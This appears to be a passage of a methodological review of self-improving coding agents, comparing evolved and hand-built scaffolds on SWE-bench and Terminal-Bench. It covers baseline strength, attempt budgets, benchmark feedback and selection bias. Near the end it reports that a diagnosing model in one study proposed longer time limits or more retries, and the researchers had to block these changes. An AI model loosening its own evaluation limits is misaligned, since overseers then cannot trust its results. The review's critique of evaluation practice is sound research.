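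On SWE-bench Pro, the researchers did run Ouroboros and Codex on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They removed every task on which either agent had found a reference solution on the web or in Git history. On the remaining 655 tasks, Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%, a difference of eight tasks. Ouroboros had the higher score before the removal.

A paired test gave a p-value of 0.40, which implies that the agents' results differed on roughly 70 to 90 tasks. On that basis, the 95% range for the true difference runs from Ouroboros scoring about 4 points below Codex to about 1.5 points above it. This is one of the most precise same-model comparisons between a self-modifying agent and a hand-built one, and it shows no advantage for either. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no score for an earlier version of Ouroboros, so it's unclear how much its own edits contributed to its score.

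## How strong the starting agent and the hand-built opponent were

Papers on self-improving agents usually report how much an agent improved on its starting agent and how it compared with a hand-built one. The researchers choose both comparison agents, and a weak choice makes the evolved agent look better. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, but a hand-built agent with two tools had already scored nearly as high as its final agent on the same model. The choice of hand-built agent can matter just as much, since hand-built agents on one model often differ by 20 points, while most reported leads of self-improving agents over hand-built ones on the same model are below 6.

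### A starting agent that rewrote whole files

The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent has a bash shell and an editor that can view, create or overwrite a file. According to the editor's description, "no partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported". The editor also clips long output, so the model may see only part of a long file, yet it has to write out the whole file to change one line. With this editor, a four-line fix to the 3,093-line file in SWE-agent's printed run would have required reproducing more than 3,000 other lines without a mistake.

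The model could have used the shell to get around this. The shell's description suggests a command for reading a range of lines, and the model could have made small edits with a script. Given the score of 20.0%, it probably often didn't, or did so badly. The editor may have been worse than having no editor. With GPT-5 mini, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 40.0% of 60 tasks with such an editor and 53.2% of all 500 without it, although the second version also had more time.

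Better models did not help the starting agent. It scored between 19% and 23% with all three models that Zhang and colleagues tried, while the evolved agent's scores ranged from 33.0% to 59.5%. The starting scaffold apparently limited the models so much that it hid the differences between them.

### Anthropic's two-tool agent at 49%

Anthropic's *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) describes a hand-built agent that also has only a bash shell and an editor. It runs until the model ends the run or the conversation exceeds 200,000 tokens. With the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 49% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

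Anthropic's simple hand-built agent therefore already scored 29 points above the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved on that starting agent by 30 points. However, Anthropic's agent was tested on all 500 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine on only 200 of them. OpenHands scored two points lower on those 200 tasks than on all 500. If Anthropic's agent also dropped two points, it would score 47%, which is 27 points above the starting agent. The remaining gap of one to three points is less than one standard error.

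The two editors differ mainly in how they change a file. In Anthropic's editor, the model gives the exact text to replace, called `old_str`, and the new text, called `new_str`. The edit goes through only if `old_str` occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the model gets an error message and can try again. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search added a command with the same rule and parameter names.

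The search may have restored editor features that people had removed. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) includes the description of an editor that follows OpenHands. The description opens almost identically to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting editor, but the editor it describes can also show part of a file and undo an edit. The starting editor looks like a cut-down version of this kind of editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the new code, may also have learned the missing commands in training.

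The two agents also differ in their prompts and workflows. Anthropic's prompt outlines a suggested approach to the task, and none of the six printed changes to the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent adds such an outline. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search added repeated attempts and a way to choose among patches, while Anthropic describes a single run that ends when the model stops. The evolved agent therefore did about as well with up to three attempts as Anthropic's agent did with one.

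OpenHands, the opponent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison, is closely related to Anthropic's agent. The blog post *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) found that OpenHands had kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message. The scores of 49% and 53% therefore come from similar designs, which makes it less likely that either was a fluke.

### SICA's rise from 17% to 53%

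SICA, the earlier system that always modifies its best agent so far, shows a similar pattern. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) began with what they call a sophisticated agent. It could delegate work to separate sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning. A separate model, the overseer, checked on the agent every 30 seconds and could redirect or stop it. But the agent's only dedicated tool for changing a file overwrote the whole file.

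SICA ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with o3-mini for its reasoning sub-agent. Its score on a fixed random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds. It started close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting score and finished close to the scores of Anthropic's agent and OpenHands.

SICA's 53% is the highest of its 16 scores on the same 50 tasks. The version before it scored 27%, the version after it scored 51%, and the last seven versions averaged 45%. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so SICA's true score could easily be a few points below Anthropic's 49%.

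The weak editor probably doesn't explain the whole rise. SICA soon wrote itself better editing tools, and its score on a separate file-editing test rose from 82% to 92% in two rounds, but its SWE-bench score was still 17%. Robeyns and colleagues also stopped each task after five minutes, which may have lowered its score. Anthropic reports that many of its agent's successful runs took hundreds of turns, which would be hard to fit into five minutes. If SICA did match Anthropic's agent under that limit, it was more efficient.

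SICA's results table lists only successive versions of SICA, with no hand-built agent. The closest thing to an outside comparison is a separate experiment on mathematics and science questions, in which o3-mini alone scored 87% on one benchmark and 79% on the other, while the whole agent averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

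### One scaffold, gains of 10 and 30 points

The Mendel Gödel Machine gives the clearest example of how the gain depends on the starting score. Its search used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. Liu and colleagues then ran the same starting and evolved agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without further search. The starting agent scored 45.0% and the evolved agent 75.0%.

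The evolved agent solved two fewer tasks with DeepSeek than with Qwen, but its gain with DeepSeek was three times as large. Liu and colleagues also report relative improvements of 14.6% for Qwen and 66.7% for DeepSeek, which exaggerate the difference in gains.

A score of 45.0% seems low for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its developer reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model solved 67% of 30 difficult tasks from the company's own engineering work, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 solves more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified in simple hand-built agents. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at least as good as Sonnet 4.5, 75.0% is roughly what an ordinary scaffold should score with it.

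However, the 67% is for a version labeled "Max", presumably the highest reasoning setting, while Liu and colleagues turned thinking mode off for the DeepSeek models and left it on for Qwen. This may be why the larger DeepSeek model solved 14 fewer tasks than Qwen in the starting agent. The evolved scaffold may have helped DeepSeek by prompting it to do some of the planning and checking it would have done in thinking mode. If so, the 30-point gain would shrink with thinking turned on. Running mini-SWE-agent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in both modes would show how much of the gain an ordinary scaffold also produces.

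DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model, also scored low in this starting agent, solving 50.0% of the Verified tasks. Ren and colleagues' starting agent, with the same model, solved 60.0% of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench Pro, which is usually the harder benchmark. The samples and settings differ, but this is another sign that Liu and colleagues' setup underused the DeepSeek models.

| Search | Model solving the tasks | Tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Start | Final | Gain in points |
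|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with o3-mini | 50 | 17% | 53% | 36 |
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30 |
| Mendel | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 60 | 33.3% | 41.7% | 8 |
| Mendel, evolved on Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 30 |
| Mendel, evolved on Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 17 |
| Huxley, large search | GPT-5 mini | 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8 |
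| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10 |

Large gains mostly come from starting agents that scored low. Chance slightly strengthens this pattern, because an unlucky low starting score also increases the measured gain.

Qwen3-Coder-Next, the exception, gained only five tasks even though it started at 33.3% and had plenty of room to improve. Liu and colleagues point out that this model is larger than Qwen3.6 and specialized for coding, but weaker at general reasoning. It scores 74.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 86.0% for Qwen3.6. They argue that a self-improving agent has to work out why it failed before it can write a useful change, and that this takes more than coding skill. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a comparison of only two models.

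### What a simple start can show

Zhang and colleagues chose a starting agent they describe as "intentionally lightweight", so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. This is a sensible way to test whether a search works at all, since a search that starts from a highly tuned agent could fail because there is little left to improve.

The controls support this reasoning, because the easy improvements were available to every version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, but not every version found them. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the best score on SWE-bench was 23.0%, three points above the starting agent's. Zhang and colleagues also found that different attempts to build a finer editing tool led to very different scores, so a good idea for a tool was not enough and the search had to test several versions of it.

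Anthropic's developers also had to work out how a model should edit files. They tried several ways of specifying edits and found string replacement the most reliable. They put considerable effort into the tool descriptions, looking for ways a model might misunderstand them. They also made the editor require full file paths, because models sometimes made mistakes about which folder they were in. A search that finds a similar tool automatically therefore does some of the engineering work that people would otherwise do.

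The savings are smaller when the tool already exists. By April 2025, anyone could read Anthropic's description of its editor or use OpenHands for free, so nobody needed a search to get from 20% to about 50% on this model. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) credits the Darwin and Mendel Gödel Machines with inventing new editing tools, but string replacement is more accurately described as reinvented.

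A search would be more useful where people have not yet built a good agent, for example for a new model that behaves unusually. It could also start from an agent that people have already developed, as Meta-Harness did with Terminus-KIRA. The resulting gains of less than 4 points are uncertain, but they estimate what a search adds to existing human work. A 30-point gain over an agent that rewrites whole files is a poor estimate of that contribution.

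### How far hand-built agents differ on one model

The opponent's strength matters because hand-built scaffolds vary widely in performance. On Princeton HAL's 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent solved 72% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its high reasoning setting. Another entry with the same model and setting, apparently HAL's own generalist agent, solved 40%. The gap is 16 tasks, or 3.4 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent samples.

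The leaderboard has two entries for each of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The two entries' scores differ by 6 to 48 points, with a median gap of 30. The largest gaps are for OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved about half the tasks in one entry and almost none in the other. A score near zero from a capable model suggests that it could not work with the scaffold, perhaps because of the format of its tool calls.

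These gaps are probably larger than those between the agents a careful researcher would choose from, since a generalist agent is not designed for fixing bugs. Among agents built for coding, the differences on SWE-bench Verified can be much smaller. In its announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reports an average of 77.2% over repeated trials for another simple agent with a bash shell and string replacement. Published scores for mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and SWE-agent on the same model are between 70.6% and 76.0%.

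Two companies that build coding agents also found that a few basic tools were hard to beat. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the score of its agent on Sonnet 4.5 changed very little when the company removed all the advanced tools, leaving only a shell and basic tools for reading, writing and editing files. Vibe Kanban observed that most agents built on Claude 4 models, including its own, did not beat Anthropic's baseline. It attributed this partly to Anthropic having trained Claude to use bash, which can do the work of most custom tools.

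Verdent concludes that SWE-bench Verified is not very sensitive to an agent's tools. If so, a near-tie on this benchmark doesn't show that two scaffolds are equally good in general, and an evolved agent should at least match a basic two-tool agent on the same model. The best agent from the Group-Evolving Agents search scored 6.2 points (about 2.2 standard errors) below Anthropic's two-tool agent on Sonnet 4.5, although the settings may have differed.

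### The spread beside the reported leads

Earlier comparisons report enough scores to show how large each self-improving or automatically improved agent's lead over its opponent was relative to the range of scores among hand-built agents.

| Base model and benchmark | Lowest hand-built score | Highest hand-built score | Spread in points | Lead over the chosen opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent, 33.6% | OpenHands, 53.0% | 19.4 | −1.0 (Darwin Gödel Machine over OpenHands) |
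| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent, 70.6% | Anthropic's agent, 77.2% | 6.6 | 4.8 (Live-SWE-agent over mini-SWE-agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2 | 58.0% | ForgeCode, 81.8% | 23.8 | 1.7 (Meta-Harness over Terminus-KIRA) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2 | OpenHands, 13.9% | Goose, 35.5% | 21.6 | 3.9 (Meta-Harness over Terminus-KIRA) |
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2 | OpenCode, 47.2% | Codex, 71.9% | 24.7 | 5.1 (Agentic Harness Engineering over Codex) |

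Every lead is smaller than the spread in its row, so a narrow result could have been a large win or, in some rows, a loss against a different opponent. Live-SWE-agent beats mini-SWE-agent by 4.8 points but trails Anthropic's agent by 1.8. The agent from Agentic Harness Engineering leads Codex by 5.1 points and would have led OpenCode by almost 30.

Some of the spread comes from differences other than the scaffolds, since different teams produced the scores with different settings, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet row may mix two versions of the model. For Opus 4.6, the spread is still at least 16.7 points if we exclude ForgeCode's score, which Lee and colleagues could not reproduce, and use Terminus-KIRA's 74.7% instead.

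Some researchers did choose strong opponents, such as OpenHands for the Darwin Gödel Machine and Codex for Agentic Harness Engineering. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent fell short of the best closed-source ones. Choosing the top agent on a leaderboard may even slightly favor the hand-built side, because the highest score among many entries is likely to be partly due to luck.

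The strongest agent on one model may not be the strongest on another. Shah and Kathrotia cite studies in which the ranking of scaffolds changed with the model. The uneven results of OpenHands against mini-SWE-agent may be another example, although the benchmark changed there as well as the model. Shah and Kathrotia also cite studies in which the tokens used per solved task varied about tenfold between scaffolds.

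A poor fit with the model can therefore weaken the hand-built scaffold in a same-model comparison too. This may have happened when SWE-agent ran on GPT-5 mini with settings from a Claude entry. Anthropic's agent did not have this disadvantage because its developers designed it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

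## What each side could spend and see

Even when two agents share a base model and the baseline is strong, one may get more attempts at each task, and its designers may have seen more of the test. The table lists these conditions for the main comparisons, and its last four columns describe the self-improving or automatically improved side. "Separate runs" means that the hand-built agent's score came from a leaderboard or an earlier publication, so nobody set a common limit for the two agents.

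| Comparison | Same model | Same tasks | Same per-task budget | Search budget | Helper model | Benchmark feedback during design | Unseen test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenHands, SWE-bench Verified | yes | yes, 200 | no, up to 3 attempts against apparently 1 | about $22,000 for 80 agents | o1 | hidden tests and results from the test tasks | none |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and Aider, Polyglot | presumably | yes, 50 | no, up to 3 attempts before submitting | 80 agents, at most $400 for testing | o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | results from the test tasks | none |
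| Huxley-Gödel Machine and SWE-agent, SWE-bench Lite | yes | yes, 300 | "matched", but limits not reported | 8,000 tests | not reported for this run | results from SWE-bench Verified | 207 of 300 |
| Live-SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | yes | yes, 500 | same caps, separate runs | no search | none | people tried its parts on 50 of the tasks | at most 450 |
| SPELL and mini-SWE-agent, SWE-bench Lite | yes | yes, 300 | same caps | no search | none | no search | no search used them |
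| Group-Evolving Agents and OpenHands, SWE-bench Verified | no | apparently, 500 | separate runs | 60 agents | o1 | results from the test tasks | none |
| Mendel Gödel Machine and GPT-5 in Aider, Polyglot | no | yes, 225 | no, different rules on attempts | 200 tests, 24 edits | none | results from 59 tasks | about 166 |
| Meta-Harness and Terminus-KIRA, Terminal-Bench 2 | yes | yes, 89 | separate runs | 10 rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 | scores and logs from the test tasks | none |
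| Agentic Harness Engineering and Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | presumably | yes, 89 | unclear | 10 rounds | none | results from the test tasks | none |

The two comparisons with equal caps on each task involve no search. The two searches used mostly unseen test tasks, but the limits are unclear for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and the model is unclear for the Mendel Gödel Machine.

### As many attempts on both sides

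If an agent fixes a certain bug half the time, it has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of writing at least one correct patch in three attempts. But it can submit only one patch, and if it picks at random, its chance of success is still 50%. The benefit of extra attempts therefore depends on how well the agent chooses among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search gave its agent both the extra attempts and a way to choose. The hand-built scaffold needs both too, or the evolved one will get credit for an advantage that any scaffold could have.

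Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of control on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with an agent that had only a bash shell. When the agent chose among five attempts by its own judgment, it beat the evolved version. In a second experiment, every method could use the hidden tests as feedback and to pick the successful attempt. The scores are averages over three models.

| Method | One attempt | Solved in at least one of five |
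|---|---|---|
| Unchanged starting agent | 67.6% | 82.0% |
| Scaffold evolved across all tasks | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Unchanged agent, shown its last attempt and test result | – | 87.1% |
| Scaffold edited separately for each task | – | 85.6% |

On average, evolving the scaffold added 2 points with one attempt, but over five attempts the unchanged agent scored 3 points higher. The five-attempt results varied by model. The evolving scaffold was 2.2 points ahead with GPT-5.4, 1.6 behind with Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.5 behind with GPT-5.4 mini.

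The two experiments also show that the gain from repeated attempts depends heavily on how the winner is chosen. Five attempts added 14.4 points when the hidden tests picked the winner, but only 4.1 when the model did. If an evolved agent has a good selection method, that may therefore count partly in its favor, which is a reason to test the same method with hand-built agents. Neither Terminal-Bench experiment included an established hand-built agent such as OpenHands.

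Extra attempts can't replace every improvement to a scaffold. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to improve scaffolds for tasks other than bug fixing. They ran the old and new versions up to 128 times per task on the same model, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On LawBench, where the model predicts the charges in a legal case, the new scaffold led by 25 points with one attempt and by 3 with 64. Most of its gain came from more reliably solving tasks that the old scaffold already solved sometimes.

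On the hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, the two improved scaffolds still led by 6 and 10 points after 128 attempts. A question from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires looking up several facts, shows how a lead can persist over many attempts. The old scaffold used its second search to restate the question and never found the page it needed. The new one searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. Bug fixing also involves gathering information step by step, so some improvements to coding scaffolds may persist in the same way. Comparing scores at several numbers of attempts would show which improvements persist.

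### The same budget for each task

Giving each side the same number of attempts only roughly matches spending, because one attempt can cost several times as much as another. On Princeton HAL's 50-task leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% and cost $464, while what seems to be HAL's generalist agent scored 40% and cost $96. The cheaper agent could have made almost five attempts for the price of one SWE-agent attempt.

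HAL reports cost next to accuracy but doesn't hold cost equal across agents. Its figures ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated input. SWE-agent uses those discounts, so the real cost gap is probably smaller. Higher spending doesn't guarantee a better score. The two entries for o3 cost $483 and $586, and the more expensive one solved no tasks.

In a cost-matched test, each agent can spend the same amount per task and can choose between one long run and several short ones. O'Connor came close to this by setting equal caps for SPELL and mini-SWE-agent.

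Wang, Zhu and colleagues also compared agents under equal budgets in long games, where self-editing did much better. Each agent could take 2,000 actions in ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The fixed scaffold was VISTA, a strong hand-built scaffold, with its memory updates turned off. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the scaffold's memory, skills and tools during play raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The self-editing agent scored higher than the fixed scaffold on 19 of the 25 games and lower on 4. With only VISTA's own memory updates turned on, the average score was 59.3.

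An agent that edits its own scaffold can outperform a good hand-built scaffold at equal cost, at least when it adapts to one long task with frequent feedback. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves less room for such gains because a shell is enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. The same may be true of SWE-bench, where agents with one or two tools do well.

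### Search budgets and engineering time

The cost of designing an agent is harder to match, and even two searches can be difficult to compare. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a search that reached 67.7% on its development tasks after 391 task runs, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5% after 1,400. But AutoSaddler spent somewhat more on writing each change, so the number of task runs overstates its savings. The benchmark was GAIA2, which isn't a coding benchmark.

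Both kinds of spending could be measured in dollars, but the amounts depend on the model and the year. A search that cost $22,000 in 2025 might cost far less with a cheaper model, even if it tested the same number of agents.

The cost of a search is also hard to compare with the cost of human work. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, $22,000 pays for just under six weeks. Nobody knows whether it took more or less work than that to make OpenHands good at SWE-bench, partly because the final code doesn't show the hours its developers spent on ideas that failed. The search also benefits from human work that isn't included in its cost, such as the public code its models learned from.

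The value of a search also depends on how often people use the resulting agent. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $6 per task, $22,000 would buy nearly 3,800 extra attempts by an existing agent. A $22,000 search that made a second and third attempt unnecessary would recover its cost after about 1,900 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent may still make those attempts, in which case the search would be worthwhile only if it led to higher scores.

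Separate figures for task runs, model costs and human hours would be more useful than a single total, because readers could then apply their own prices.

### Fast Tree-search

The abstract of an early version of *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search* reports a much cheaper search, which cost $25 and raised GPT-5 mini's pass rate on part of SWE-bench Verified "by over 11%" in fewer than three self-improvement steps. The abstract doesn't make clear whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If the pass rate started at 40%, an 11-point gain would raise it to 51%, while a relative gain of 11% would raise it to only about 44%.

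The later full paper, *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* by Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), fits the first reading better. The method saves money by having a model compare new agents before running expensive tests:

1. In the SWE-bench experiments, GPT-5 studies failed runs and edits an agent's code.
2. GPT-5.4 compares the new version's code with that of up to ten strong earlier versions, one at a time, and picks the better of each pair. It sees no benchmark tasks or results.
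3. The control program turns these wins and losses into a strength θ for each version, so that version i beats version j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ).
4. To choose the next parent, the program gives each version the weight e^(−(a + b))/(1 + v). Here a and b are its ranks by test score and by strength, with 0 for the best, and v is the number of times it has already been a parent.

Higher-ranked versions also get tested first. On Polyglot, one comparison cost about 4 cents, so judging a new version cost at most 44 cents. Testing it on 50 exercises with o3-mini cost $6.

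For SWE-bench, Fu and colleagues used the same 60 Verified tasks as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's smaller search and the same starting agent, which scored 40.0%. They ran one search with the judge and one without, then reran two agents from each search three times. The averages below exclude the original search scores.

| Agent on GPT-5 mini | Score in the search | Average of three reruns |
|---|---|---|
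| Judge's first choice | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Judge's second choice | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Highest score, search without a judge | 51.7% | 42.2% |
| Next-highest score, search without a judge | 48.3% | 51.1% |

The agents the judge chose scored about 9 and 13 points higher than the starting agent, although the starting agent ran only once. A gain of around 11 points is therefore believable. The judge's contribution is less certain, because each kind of search was run only once and the fourth agent did well without the judge.

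The savings are impressive, but the final agents are not especially strong. Mini-SWE-agent would probably solve about 60% of these tasks with GPT-5 mini, and Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%. Fu and colleagues' results tables include no hand-built agents. The search also used stronger models than GPT-5 mini to write and judge the changes.

### The best of 40 equal agents

In the search without a judge, the top scorer did worst on the reruns. This is what selection bias can look like, and an invented example shows how large it can get. Suppose a search produces 40 versions of an agent, all of which would solve 45% of a large pool of tasks. Each version attempts 60 tasks, so its score has a standard error of

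√(0.45 × 0.55 / 60) ≈ 6.4 percentage points.

The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring version will therefore score about 14 points (2.16 × 6.4) too high and appear to solve 59% of tasks, even though no version is better than any other. If the starting agent also solves 45%, the search will seem to have improved it by 14 points.

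That calculation treats the 40 scores as independent. But versions often attempt the same 60 tasks, many of which are easy or impossible for all of them, so their scores vary less. In Fu and colleagues' reruns, one agent's score had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. With that spread, the best of 40 equal versions would score about 7 points too high. But equally good versions can be better at different tasks, which would raise the bias back towards 14 points.

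Retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes the bias if the researchers report only the new score. Luck on the first 60 tasks doesn't affect the new ones, so the expected score returns to 45%. Rerunning the same 60 tasks removes only the luck of a particular run, so a version that happens to suit those tasks keeps its advantage.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests reduce the bias without removing it. Suppose the winner in the example attempts 140 more tasks and the researchers combine all 200 results. The expected score is

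(60 × 59% + 140 × 45%) / 200 ≈ 49%,

so the overstatement falls from 14 points to about 4. Reporting only the 140 later tasks would bring it to zero if just one version had gone on to them. Choosing the best of several such versions brings some of the bias back.

A similar drop occurred in a real search. On 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fu and colleagues' starting agent solved 14 and the highest-scoring new agent solved 19, an apparent gain of 10 percentage points. Over three runs of all 89 tasks, the new agent averaged 28.1% and the starting agent 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred had solved 18 of the 50 tasks but averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark.

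*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found the same problem in scaffolds for competition mathematics. The evolved scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the questions used to select them and a new set. The new questions were probably harder, but accuracy fell by only about 5% for a hand-built scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, and this scaffold beat all the evolved ones on the new questions. When the researchers retested promising candidates more often during the search, they found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers.

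Some coding studies score the final agent on tasks that were not used to guide the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* used 64 Polyglot exercises for the search and 145 others for the final score. On one of the paper's held-out sets, an agent chosen by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method scored 85.1%, compared with 81.2% for the starting agent. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names independent validation as one of the field's central constraints.

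People who build agents by hand also use public benchmarks to decide which changes to keep. Wang, Piękos and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of agent may overfit. If ten versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score up to 3.4 points too high on all 500 Verified tasks, which is more than several of the leads in this literature. Correcting a hand-built agent's score would require knowing how many versions its developers tried. Testing on fresh tasks avoids this problem for both kinds of agent.

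### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better comparison could use GPT-5 mini for every agent and start from two hand-written agents, mini-SWE-agent and a weak one that can only rewrite whole files. Researchers would run five searches and five control searches from each. The control searches would test the same number of edits but make every edit directly to the starting agent, so that improvements can't build on each other.

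In the final test, every agent would run both with one attempt and with three attempts, under the same spending cap and with the same way of choosing a patch. The cap has to be outside the code that agents can edit. In Fu and colleagues' Polyglot runs, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes proposed longer time limits or more retries, and the researchers had to block these changes.

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
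|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with one attempt and with three | the effect of extra attempts |
| Agents evolved from the weak start and mini-SWE-agent | whether a search can replace human design |
| Agents evolved from mini-SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent itself | what a search adds to human design |
| Full searches and control searches | whether improvements build on each other |

The test tasks should come from projects that no search has used, and should date from after the model's training data ends. The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two agents get different results on the same task. Ouroboros and Codex probably did so on around 12% of their tasks. At that rate, a paired test would need about 590 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point lead.

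A paired test can show that one evolved agent is better than mini-SWE-agent, but not that the search method reliably finds better agents. To test the method, the researchers would calculate the lead over mini-SWE-agent for each of the five searches and use the variation among the five leads to estimate the uncertainty of their average.

At about 5 cents per attempt, running 22 agents three times on 590 tasks would cost about $2,000. Twenty searches of 800 tests each would add $800, plus the cost of writing the edits. The evolved agents might cost more to run, but even at several times these prices, the whole experiment would cost less than the Darwin Gödel Machine's single search on SWE-bench.
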